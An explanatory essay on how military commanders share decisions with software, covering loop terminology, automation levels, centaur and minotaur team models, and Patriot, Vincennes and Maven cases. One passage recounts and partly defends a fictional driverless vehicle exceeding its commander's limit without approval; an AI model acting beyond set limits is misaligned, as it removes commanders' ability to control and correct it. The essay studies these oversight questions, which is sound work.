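# Human-machine teaming in military command, and how much control commanders would give up

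## What does it mean for a commander to share a decision with a machine?

Human-machine teaming in military command divides a commander's work between people and software. The software finds, sorts, predicts or proposes, and an officer with legal authority decides. The idea is decades older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). An essay in E-International Relations (2022) traces the US Department of Defense's interest in automated data processing for command back to at least the 1960s. In the 1980s the department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a decade-long programme whose aims included software to process combat data and help commanders understand complex situations. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, now raises similar hopes.

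Suppose a brigade headquarters receives a report on a vehicle near a road junction. Software has matched drone video against the labelled pictures in its training data, and the screen shows 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, along with a recommendation to strike it with long-range artillery. The vehicle is moving, and the commander has a few minutes to answer. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report Arthur Holland Michel prepared for the International Committee of the Red Cross, presents nearly the same output in its preface as an example of where such software is heading.

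The score estimates only how likely it is that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank. If it is accurate, about 15 in every 100 such reports concern something else, and nobody can tell from the number alone which ones. The score does not establish whether the vehicle is a lawful target or whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In the ICRC's view, a person must make those legal judgements, whatever a technical indicator shows.

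Command is the legal authority to decide and give orders, held by the officer who is responsible for the result. The U.S. Army's doctrine on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), assigns this authority to a human being: "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Control is the narrower activity of directing and monitoring how others carry out a decision, with the ability to change or stop it. For example, a commander exercises command when she orders a strike at a road junction, and control when she keeps a drone overhead and halts the guns because a bus has pulled up beside the target.

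The software in this case is a decision support system, which gives a commander information, options or recommendations to accept or reject. Even a route planner is a decision support system. The recommended strike is a course of action, meaning a candidate plan for reaching a military objective. The screen shows only this one, but others include a second pass by the drone or waiting. U.S. Army doctrine describes decision making as selecting the course of action most favourable to the mission, and says that part of the skill is knowing whether to decide at all.

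The officers and the software form a human-machine team, in which people and software share a task and each do part of the sensing, judging, deciding or acting. Some researchers dislike the word "team". The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers terms such as "supertools" because they make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people remain in control. The report keeps the metaphor, mainly because people and software that depend on each other need to coordinate, as members of any team do. It rejects the idea that teammates must have equal authority or responsibility, which removes much of the objection to using the word for command.

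The strike is also one pass through the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. According to the ICRC report, a commander who wants to destroy something must locate and positively identify it, learn what surrounds it, and plan an attack that fits the available weapons, the rules of engagement and the law. During the attack the headquarters keeps watching, because the target may move or civilians may arrive. Afterwards analysts check whether the strike achieved its objective. These steps can take weeks or months in planned operations but only seconds in air defence. The strike on the vehicle at the junction falls in between.

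### The loop and where to draw it

Public debate usually describes the human's role in such a process by its position relative to "the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three positions for robotic weapons. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop supervises and can stop the action, and a person out of the loop takes no part once the system has started. The commander at the junction is in the loop if the guns fire only after she approves. She would be on the loop if the guns fired at any vehicle the software classed as a tank unless she intervened, and out of the loop if they did so with no one watching. Official terms do not match these positions exactly. A Human Rights Watch briefing paper (2013) found that the term "autonomous weapon system" in the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons covers both unsupervised and supervised weapons.

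A deeper weakness of the labels is that a person's position depends on how one draws the loop, as Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* (2026). His example is adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, since she steers and decides when to switch the system on. But she is on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, because she merely watches the system do it. The same ambiguity leads experts to contradict each other about what could be the same system. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, argues that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine.

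DiNapoli adds that the labels set no minimum for what the person contributes. An officer who studies the evidence and one who presses a button whenever a red light comes on are both in the loop. The labels are still useful for seeing at a glance whether force can follow without a human act, but they indicate very little about who shaped that act.

### A decision as a process

By the time a commander has a response to approve, people and software have already shaped the decision. Someone chose which sensors to buy and where to fly the drone, which determined the roads the headquarters could see. Software then filtered the video and discarded most of it. A classifier compared what remained with its training data, and another component turned "tank" into "threat", which is a prediction about behaviour that no camera can observe directly. A planning tool then generated possible responses, scored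 them and put one at the top.

An essay in E-International Relations argues that a decision is the output of a process, and that treating it as a single moment hides most of what AI changes. It compares the process to a recipe. A cook who uses chilli instead of nutmeg has changed the dinner before anyone eats it, and an armed force that adds software to its planning may likewise have given up some human control before the commander sees a plan.

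Errors travel along the same path. The ICRC report gives the example of a mapping system that puts a civilian building in the wrong place, which can distort all later analysis and planning for the area. At the junction, the artillery recommendation might follow correctly from a map that omits a school, and the commander could examine the recommendation carefully and find nothing wrong. Older rule-based tools are easier to check because they always return the same output for the same input, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine-learning systems may give different outputs for similar inputs, and a user may be unable to tell why.

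The larger concern in the report is that one system can identify the target, estimate the damage and choose the weapon, tasks once done by separate people, and present a single result. Humans may then only approve or refuse a finished plan, so their many judgements along the way are reduced to one, whether to rely on the system. That judgement becomes harder as the system takes over more steps.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by US Army researchers, describes a future software suite that would generate, analyse and compare courses of action almost instantly, while people correct the plans, adjust the selection criteria and make the final choice. No one has fielded the suite. In one of the paper's fictional scenes, a major under rocket attack receives three alternatives ranked by expected success, sees that the first two score much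 higher, and spends the available minutes on those. The major makes a well-informed choice between those two, but rules out the third because of its score and never examines how the software produced the scores.

Designers also take part in the process, sometimes years before a decision is made. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. A Navy investigation blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli cites the case to show how focusing on the person at the controls draws attention away from earlier choices. The accident involved no AI or targeting, so it supports only the general point that a design can contribute to operators' errors.

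### Formal and effective authority

An economics paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), makes a distinction that fits the commander's position well. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she will often choose not to when the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are reasonably close.

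Their model makes this precise. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at first neither knows what any of them is worth. The superior learns the values with probability *E*, and the effort costs her *g(E)*, which rises steeply as *E* approaches certainty. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*. When the superior is informed she picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. When she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is therefore

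*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

The middle term, *(1 − E)·e*, is the probability that the subordinate has real authority, and it can be large. Suppose a commander has time to look properly into one report in ten, and her staff or software has a sound proposal nine times in ten. Their proposals then determine 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of her decisions, even though she keeps the right to refuse every one of them.

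In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior does best to approve a subordinate's proposal because choosing blindly could leave her with something worse, so her approval need not be a sign of laziness. They list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a headquarters with hundreds of reports and only minutes for each faces both.

The model describes human organisations, so it fits machines only partly. Software has no career to advance, so *α* has to stand for something else, most naturally the match between what the software optimises and what the commander wants. The main argument for delegation, that a human subordinate with a free hand has more reason to look for good projects, doesn't carry over either, because a program works no harder when given authority. The model therefore explains how a commander can lose influence to a machine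 better than it justifies giving the machine a formal right to decide.

In a report for the ICRC, Holland Michel insists that a decision is a human act, even when the person does exactly what the system proposes. This is sound as a statement about formal authority and responsibility, but it leaves open how much the person contributed to the decision.

### Three ways of giving up control

In open delegation, the commander states in advance that certain decisions, within certain limits, no longer need to come to her. Armies did this with people long before they had software. Under mission command, a doctrine with roots in nineteenth-century Prussia, the commander states the aim and limits, and subordinates choose how to act within them. Staffs also do this in written plans. US Army and Marine Corps planners mark "decision points", when they expect the commander to have to choose, and list courses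 of action for the conditions that might hold by then. Launching an autonomous weapon is also open delegation, because the commander has settled beforehand what it may strike. US Army doctrine allows commanders to delegate authority, but they remain responsible to the echelon above. Open delegation leaves the clearest record of all the ways to give up control, and a commander can narrow the limits the next day.

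Deference happens case by case. The commander defers when she accepts the report on the vehicle although she could refuse it. Whether she is right to do so depends on how her reliance compares with the quality of the advice, and researchers use three terms for the possibilities. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when she orders the strike on the strength of the 85 per cent although cloud hides half the picture. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output although it is at least as reliable as the alternative, as when she dismisses the report in favour of a tired lookout with a worse record. Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. With calibrated trust, she would rely on the software for tanks in open desert and doubt it for vehicles under trees, provided that its record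 differs in that way.

Finally, a commander can lose influence without noticing, because the system shaped her options before she saw them. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, calls this losing control over "choice architecture". A system that sets the number and variety of options can steer people towards choices they would not have reached independently, often without their awareness. The piece also warns that oversight may be illusory when the person relies on exactly the same inputs as the machine. If the commander has only the drone feed and the software's summary, she can check whether the summary follows from the feed, but she cannot discover what both have missed.

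Human staffs have always filtered reports and ranked plans for commanders, so the right comparison for a machine-filtered decision is a staff-filtered one. They differ in two ways. A commander can ask a staff officer why a plan was dropped, while the ICRC observes that the assumptions inside complex machine-learning systems are hard to make available to users. Officers working on separate steps also have some chance of catching one another's mistakes, and that chance shrinks when a single system does all the steps.

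### What "how much control" could be measured by

It is better to describe a shared decision step by step than with a single percentage. The share of recommendations that a commander overrules, for instance, is easy to count, but a low figure could mean excellent advice or no scrutiny. The National Academies report divides autonomy into two questions, autonomy from whom and autonomy to do what, and we can ask both about every stage from sensor placement to damage assessment. The commander at the junction has handed over the search and the ranking but kept the approval.

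The same step in a decision can matter little or enormously, depending on the stakes. Software might select from a ranked list to choose which of two roads a supply convoy takes, or to choose which vehicles to destroy. A commander might reasonably give up a great deal of control over the first choice and almost none over the second, so an average across the two would not accurately describe either.

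The last measure is the commander's power to reverse a decision. A formal right to say no counts for little if she lacks the means to use it. Boardman and Butcher, whose work for a NATO working group is summarised in the National Academies report, concluded that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. "Meaningful human control" is a contested standard, but an observer could look for each of these conditions in a headquarters. Time is the easiest to check. The commander can send the drone back for another look until the vehicle drives off, and she can cancel the fire mission until the guns fire. After that, she can stop the next round but not the shell already in the air.

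## What ways of dividing the work have been proposed?

Most proposals for dividing work between commanders and machines assume that the two are good at different things. The American psychologist Licklider set out an early and influential version of this idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), and writers who call such partnerships "symbiotic" are using his word. In biology, symbiosis is a close association between two unlike organisms. Licklider's example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva feeds inside the tree. Neither species can do without the other.

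He based his division of labour partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into a comparable form, then took only seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but thought it suggested that machines should take over the searching, calculating and plotting. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely situations, which together are often too probable to ignore. The computer could make elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action where the statistics allowed. In diagnosis and pattern matching, however, he expected it to have "a clearly secondary status". This part of his division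 looks most outdated now, since pattern matching is the main job of software that finds tanks in drone video.

Licklider had commanders in mind as well as scientists. With the computers of his day, an officer directing a battle with a computer's help would formulate the problem one day, see a programmer the next, and get twenty feet of printed numbers the following week. Licklider thought it dangerous to assume that a commander would have more than ten minutes for a critical decision, so the computer had to answer while the commander was still thinking about the problem.

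Licklider expected the partnership to do intellectual work much better than people could alone, but he did not expect it to last forever. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. One objection to his scheme is that any list of human and machine strengths goes out of date, which he had conceded by treating his list as provisional.

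An example helps compare his division with later ones. Suppose a convoy of twelve supply trucks and two escort vehicles is on a road when the radar on one escort detects several small drones three kilometres away. At 30 metres a second, the drones will arrive in 100 seconds. Each escort carries an automatic gun and a jammer, which cuts a drone's radio link. The convoy commander rides in the first escort and has a radio link to brigade headquarters. A friendly unit nearby is flying its own drones.

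Under Licklider's plan, the commander has already set the goal of delivering the trucks without hitting friendly drones. She thinks of possible responses, the computer works out what each would achieve, and she chooses or rejects them. If the radio fails, she can carry on because her computer is in the vehicle with her. But in 100 seconds, she has time to ask it perhaps two or three questions.

### Levels of automation

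Licklider described which kinds of work each side would do, but he did not set out how far a machine may go before a person has to act. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank addressed that in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, with a scale of ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000 in roughly these terms:

| Level | What the computer does |
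|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
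| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale assumes the goal is already set. Levels 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop, with the machine generating options from level 2. At level 6 she is on the loop and has her last chance to veto an action. From level 7 upwards she learns of an action only afterwards, if at all.

For the convoy, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the commander doesn't respond. At level 5 the guns fire only with her approval, so if she is busy with a burning truck, the drones get through. At level 6 the software displays a countdown and then fires unless she stops it, so it may shoot down a friendly drone while she is busy. If approval had to come from brigade headquarters, a radio failure would likewise prevent the guns from firing at level 5 and let them fire at level 6.

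The 2000 paper's main contribution was to divide a decision into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. In the convoy, the radar could search by itself and the gun could aim itself, while the choice of whether to shoot stayed at level 5. The paper proposed judging each setting first by its effect on the human operator, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

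Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, object that existing frameworks typically rely on fixed levels of autonomy, which fail to adapt when conditions change. However, the scale does not require a permanent setting, and the 2000 paper allowed for levels that shift with the situation, which it called adaptive automation. McDowell and colleagues, the US Army researchers who imagined a suite of planning software, also reject any single arrangement. They draw on earlier work in which the right form of partnership depends on how complex the task is, how much time is available and how certain the information is. By that standard, the convoy commander might approve each shot at a lone drone but let the software act by itself against twenty.

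### Who directs whom

Military writers have also asked, more broadly, whether the person or the machine leads the team. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became a defence analyst, compared the team to a centaur, a creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In this team, the human directs and the machine supplies speed and precision. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, took the image from "advanced chess", in which a human player tries out moves on a chess program before choosing one. Garry Kasparov founded advanced chess after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue.

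Scharre argued that machine intelligence is brittle. Software can beat people at narrow tasks, but it often fails badly outside the conditions its programmers allowed for, whereas people adapt. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* summarises the human's part in his centaur as fail-safe, moral compass and overseer. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, describe the working system he held up as a model, a US radar-directed gun known as C-RAM that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The gun can engage targets without supervision, but doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, which reduces the risk of hitting friendly forces.

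If the convoy team is a centaur, the commander sets the aim, the software matches each drone with a jammer or gun, and she approves or refuses every engagement. She might notice that one drone is coming from the friendly unit's position and hold fire on it. She can still do this if she loses contact with headquarters, because she is with the convoy. Scharre gave this as a reason armed forces will still need people forward on the battlefield. But if she loses contact with the second escort, its gun can't fire unless somebody in that vehicle has the authority to approve.

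The centaur's supporters relied heavily on the example of chess, which no longer supports their case. CNAS (2015), Scharre's research institute, said that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would also be the best in combat. But in the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast debate with Sparrow, Scharre said that the human no longer adds any value in chess and "just gets in the way". He described Kasparov's replacement for the centaur, a "shepherd" who only picks the right program for each job. In his original claim about brittleness, Scharre had also made an exception for major advances in methods such as neural networks, which have since occurred.

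In reply, Scharre says that war is much more complicated than a board game and gives an adversary many more ways to do the unexpected. He adds that some tasks may belong to people for moral reasons, however well a machine performs them. The first reply could stop being true, as the claim about chess did. The moral one would still apply, but acting on it may put a military at a disadvantage. An article in War on the Rocks warns that if human-machine teams perform poorly, the Pentagon would have to choose between letting AI act without oversight and ceding an advantage to less scrupulous adversaries.

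The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to lead human-machine teams in many kinds of fighting. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They argue that AI has advanced faster at planning than robots have at handling objects or crossing mud and rubble, so the people who choose targets are easier to replace than the people who load and repair the guns.

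Sparrow and Henschke note that algorithms already direct people in Amazon's warehouses, telling workers what to collect and where to find it. The system stores goods wherever that saves collection time, so the workers could not find anything without it. In combat, Sparrow and Henschke expect software that draws on many sensors to detect more than any one soldier can. A soldier who overrides it may then endanger everyone nearby, and its advice will come to feel like an order.

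Sparrow and Henschke suspect that even Scharre's own example, C-RAM, is really a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. Licklider had noticed something similar in 1950s control systems, where people mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiotic.

In a minotaur convoy, brigade headquarters sets the goal of getting the trucks through. The software then tells the drivers to scatter, assigns drones to the guns as targets and sends a soldier out with a portable jammer. The commander can countermand any of this, but she has less information than the software and only 100 seconds to act. If the radio fails, software on board the escort would go on directing the crews, but if the software runs at headquarters, the crews lose the only direction they have practised following.

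The main objection is that no machine should have the authority to send people to their deaths. Sparrow and Henschke first put this in Kant's terms, saying that we must never treat people merely as means and that it is hard to see how a machine could show them that respect. They also give a version from republican political thought, which holds that people who live under arbitrary power are not free. A machine's power looks arbitrary because a machine cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons. They reply that human officers also send soldiers to die out of military necessity, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible. Their reply is incomplete, since a soldier can at least ask a human officer for reasons, and they admit to a lasting sense that something would be wrong.

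### Control in the exchange

Sparrow and Henschke concede that their contrast is overdrawn, because who is in charge depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. An AI squad leader directs its soldiers, but a human officer may direct the AI. Under the further idea of distributed agency, control over a decision belongs to the interaction between people and machines rather than to either alone. Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that armed forces are interested in using AI for decisions with very different levels of risk, from logistics and recruitment to intelligence and targeting.

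In 1960, Licklider described a case in which he thought it would be difficult to separate a person's contribution neatly from a computer's. Both find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer then suggests a course of action that agrees with the person's intuition. He wrote that the example was realistic because the American air-defence system SAGE already suggested courses of action.

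In the convoy, both people and software shape even the goal. The commander orders that the trucks be protected, but the program's scoring rule sets whether a damaged truck counts for as much as a lost one. The options come partly from the software and partly from what the crews have practised. Anything that can interrupt the process works as a veto. For instance, a technician may have raised the radar's detection threshold to stop false alarms from birds, which also kept a slow drone off the commander's screen. When communications fail, influence shifts to whichever people and machines can still reach each other.

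Distributed agency describes influence, so responsibility can still follow formal authority. This answers the possible objection that nobody is responsible if control is everywhere. An investigator could use the idea to trace how the convoy came to shoot down a friendly drone, and still hold the commander responsible for the order. The idea is much less useful for designing the convoy's defences, because it doesn't recommend a particular division of the work.

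Co-learning is more definite, because it makes the division change as each partner adapts to the other. Maathuis and Cools built a simulation of a human-AI team with six quantities that rise and fall over time. These are the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation (*S*), the human's trust in the AI (*T*), the AI's authority (*U*) and the human's mental workload. Authority changes at the rate

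*dU/dt = k₁·T + k₂·S − k₃·σ*

where *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment and the three *k*s are weights. More trust and better shared awareness thus give the AI more authority, and more uncertainty takes some away.

The test case is an hour of planning for a cyberattack on a coastal city's air-defence network, which might also cut a hospital's data links. The human and the AI together weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. At the start *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The AI's authority begins at 0.20 and initially rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18. For half an hour both partners learn and the AI's authority grows gradually. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce that authority step by step. The AI abruptly loses its authority, and the calculated military advantage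 turns negative.

Maathuis and Cools assumed these values, so the run shows how their equations behave but is not evidence about real officers. They intend the AI's authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but at the starting levels of trust and awareness, it would still rise slightly (at a rate of 0.0175) even if *σ* jumped to 1. On this equation alone, the AI would lose authority only after trust or shared awareness had dropped.

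A convoy team that learns together would start learning long before the attack. On earlier journeys, the crews would have corrected the software when it mistook birds for drones, and the commander would have learned that its warnings are poor when the sun is low. People still set the goal, but both they and the software propose options and explain them. The commander can refuse a proposal, and the system reduces its own authority when uncertainty or her workload gets too high. In the simulation, an overload also slows the arrival of new tasks, which suits a planning cell. On the road, the enemy decides how many drones arrive, so reducing the software's authority would give more work to a commander who already has too much.

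The simulation has no separate variable for communications. A broken link would presumably reduce shared awareness and raise uncertainty, both of which reduce the AI's authority. The gun on the second escort would then lose its autonomy just when nobody could give it orders.

A more general objection is that a partner that keeps changing is hard to predict, and getting to know it better may not help. Maathuis and Cools themselves cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand their robot partner better, but the teams did not necessarily perform better. In response, they propose that both partners explain their reasoning and uncertainties as they adapt, and take part in joint training exercises. This would make changes easier to notice, though explanations take time to read.

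### Command by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think a machine should gain freedom to act when it loses contact. They argue that meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, gives up the speed that made automation attractive. It may also need a constant radio link, which the enemy could jam. They prefer to extend mission command, which Western armies profess but practise differently, from human subordinates to machines. The commander would tell the machine its aim and limits, and also how much risk it may accept.

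Their illustration is a fictional evacuation under fire. Enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so a commander entrusts an unconscious soldier to a driverless vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under trees. The order puts concealment ahead of speed and requires the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust from the dry track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this but has no connection, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves once the message gets through.

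Before the convoy leaves, the commander might order it to reach the depot by dusk, jam any drone within two kilometres, and never fire towards the village. The software chooses responses within those limits, and she can cancel its choice while the link works. If the enemy cuts the link to the second escort, that escort's gun continues under the same order.

A further problem arises when several machines lose touch with each other. In the rocket attack that McDowell and colleagues imagine, jamming leaves each unit's software to rank plans using only what its own sensors detect. Most units are likely to have one cautious plan near the top of their lists, but a distant battalion will probably not see the better plan at all. A captain has to take a risk to get a short message through to it. Similarly, the two escorts might both fire at the same drone and leave another alone.

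The evacuation story also shows the strongest objection to the model, which is that the vehicle broke its limit when nobody could enforce it. The breach caused the ambulance only a small delay, but a similar breach by an armed vehicle could mean a shot towards the village. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a good human subordinate would have done the same, that the vehicle had passed evaluation and certification for such missions, and that people can check its decisions afterwards. This is a fair defence of a detour, but checking a decision to fire afterwards would not undo the shot.

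An earlier version of the idea works better when an escort is cut off. Hepworth and colleagues credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who modelled it on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Devitt's directives specify in advance which bounded actions a machine may take in a range of scenarios. Such a directive could restrict the escort to jamming.

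In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker considered which principles of mission command a machine could satisfy, and gave mixed verdicts on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues use their vignette to argue that the answer is yes for all four, with qualifications for two. A story can't establish this, because they wrote the vehicle's success themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding in such a team. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust is unattainable, because a commander can have confidence in the vehicle but it can't trust her in return. They think this one-way confidence may be enough for a bounded task under human oversight.

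### The objection to "team"

Several of these models call the machine a teammate or partner, and critics object that such words suggest it shares the responsibility. The National Academies answer that teammates need not have equal authority or responsibility, but this addresses the definition, not how soldiers behave. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its possible actions. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with him and treat it like the platoon's working dog. Hepworth and colleagues also suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are fit to do. They say they do not mean to humanise the machines, but soldiers who see a rank may well do so.

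The word "centaur" can also make a purchase more attractive, because the creature's human head suggests to officers that the machine will do only the routine work. In the U.S. Army War College debate, Sparrow observed that nobody sells AI to professionals by telling them it will do the parts of the job they love. Sellers promise that it will do the routine work, and Sparrow warned against believing them.

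The National Academies' answer still holds for the convoy. The commander is responsible for the order to fire, even though a gunner and a driver help defend the convoy, and replacing the gunner with software does not change that. Hepworth and colleagues also keep humans in command, but they place accountability with the whole military unit, with its established rules and controls. If the convoy's software shoots down a friendly drone, the unit may have to explain its training and testing. But US Army doctrine gives command to an individual, so the commander remains responsible too.

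## How much have commanders already handed over?

Air defence is the oldest case of commanders letting machines act within limits set in advance, because an incoming missile leaves little time for a human to decide. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but only under narrow conditions and using parameters that a person has chosen. An officer who switches such a system to automatic leaves it to determine whether each object on the radar fits those parameters.

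Later systems help with more of the targeting cycle, but the public knows less about them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviewed open sources and warned that the precise role of such software in a particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access. The public knows more about air defence because fatal errors there led to official inquiries.

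### Patriot and Vincennes

The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one by features such as speed and flight path. In automatic mode, the system can also fire on its own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

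The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

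A wider review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating protocol had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Relying on automation made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If only one sortie in 20,000 had produced a false alarm that led to a launch, the batteries would have shot down about two friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

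On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and directs the ship's missiles. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from data recorded by Aegis that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and suggested that stress had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

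*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the *Vincennes* to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Navy's findings support only the narrower claim that Aegis had the right altitude and the right code. People had to work out from these what the aircraft was, and they misread or misreported them. The captain acted largely on what his crew called out, so he may never have had a correct identification to reject.

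In the Tornado case, the software classified the aircraft and people accepted its classification. On the *Vincennes*, people classified the aircraft themselves and got it wrong despite having good data. A person authorised the launch both times, but the software had much more influence over the decision to fire on the Tornado, so human authorisation alone reveals little about how much control people had. The two cases can't show which arrangement is safer, since they are known only because they ended in disaster.

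### Maven, from finding a target to assessing the strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which now supports most of the targeting cycle. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Officers used to consult eight or nine systems for this work. They still select the target and the means of attack, but can now do both by clicking on one screen.

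The most quoted figure for Maven's effect concerns staff numbers. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only 20 people, performed comparably to the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000. This compares output per person and doesn't establish that the targets were equally well chosen. Some of the 2,000 presumably did clerical work that could be dropped without loss, but others may have noticed when something about a target looked wrong. The figure doesn't show how many of their judgements the software now makes and how many no one makes.

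Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Palantir has had time to improve the software since then, so these figures may not describe the version that US forces used in 2026.

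The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest known test. The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Senior officials told reporters that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that he also said people kept the final decision on what to attack and when.

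The essay in War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This assumes that one person makes every decision in turn. If 50 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Staffs had also prepared many of the targets long before the war. The 86-second figure is therefore a good indication of the pressure on the whole system, but it doesn't reliably show how long anyone looked at a particular target.

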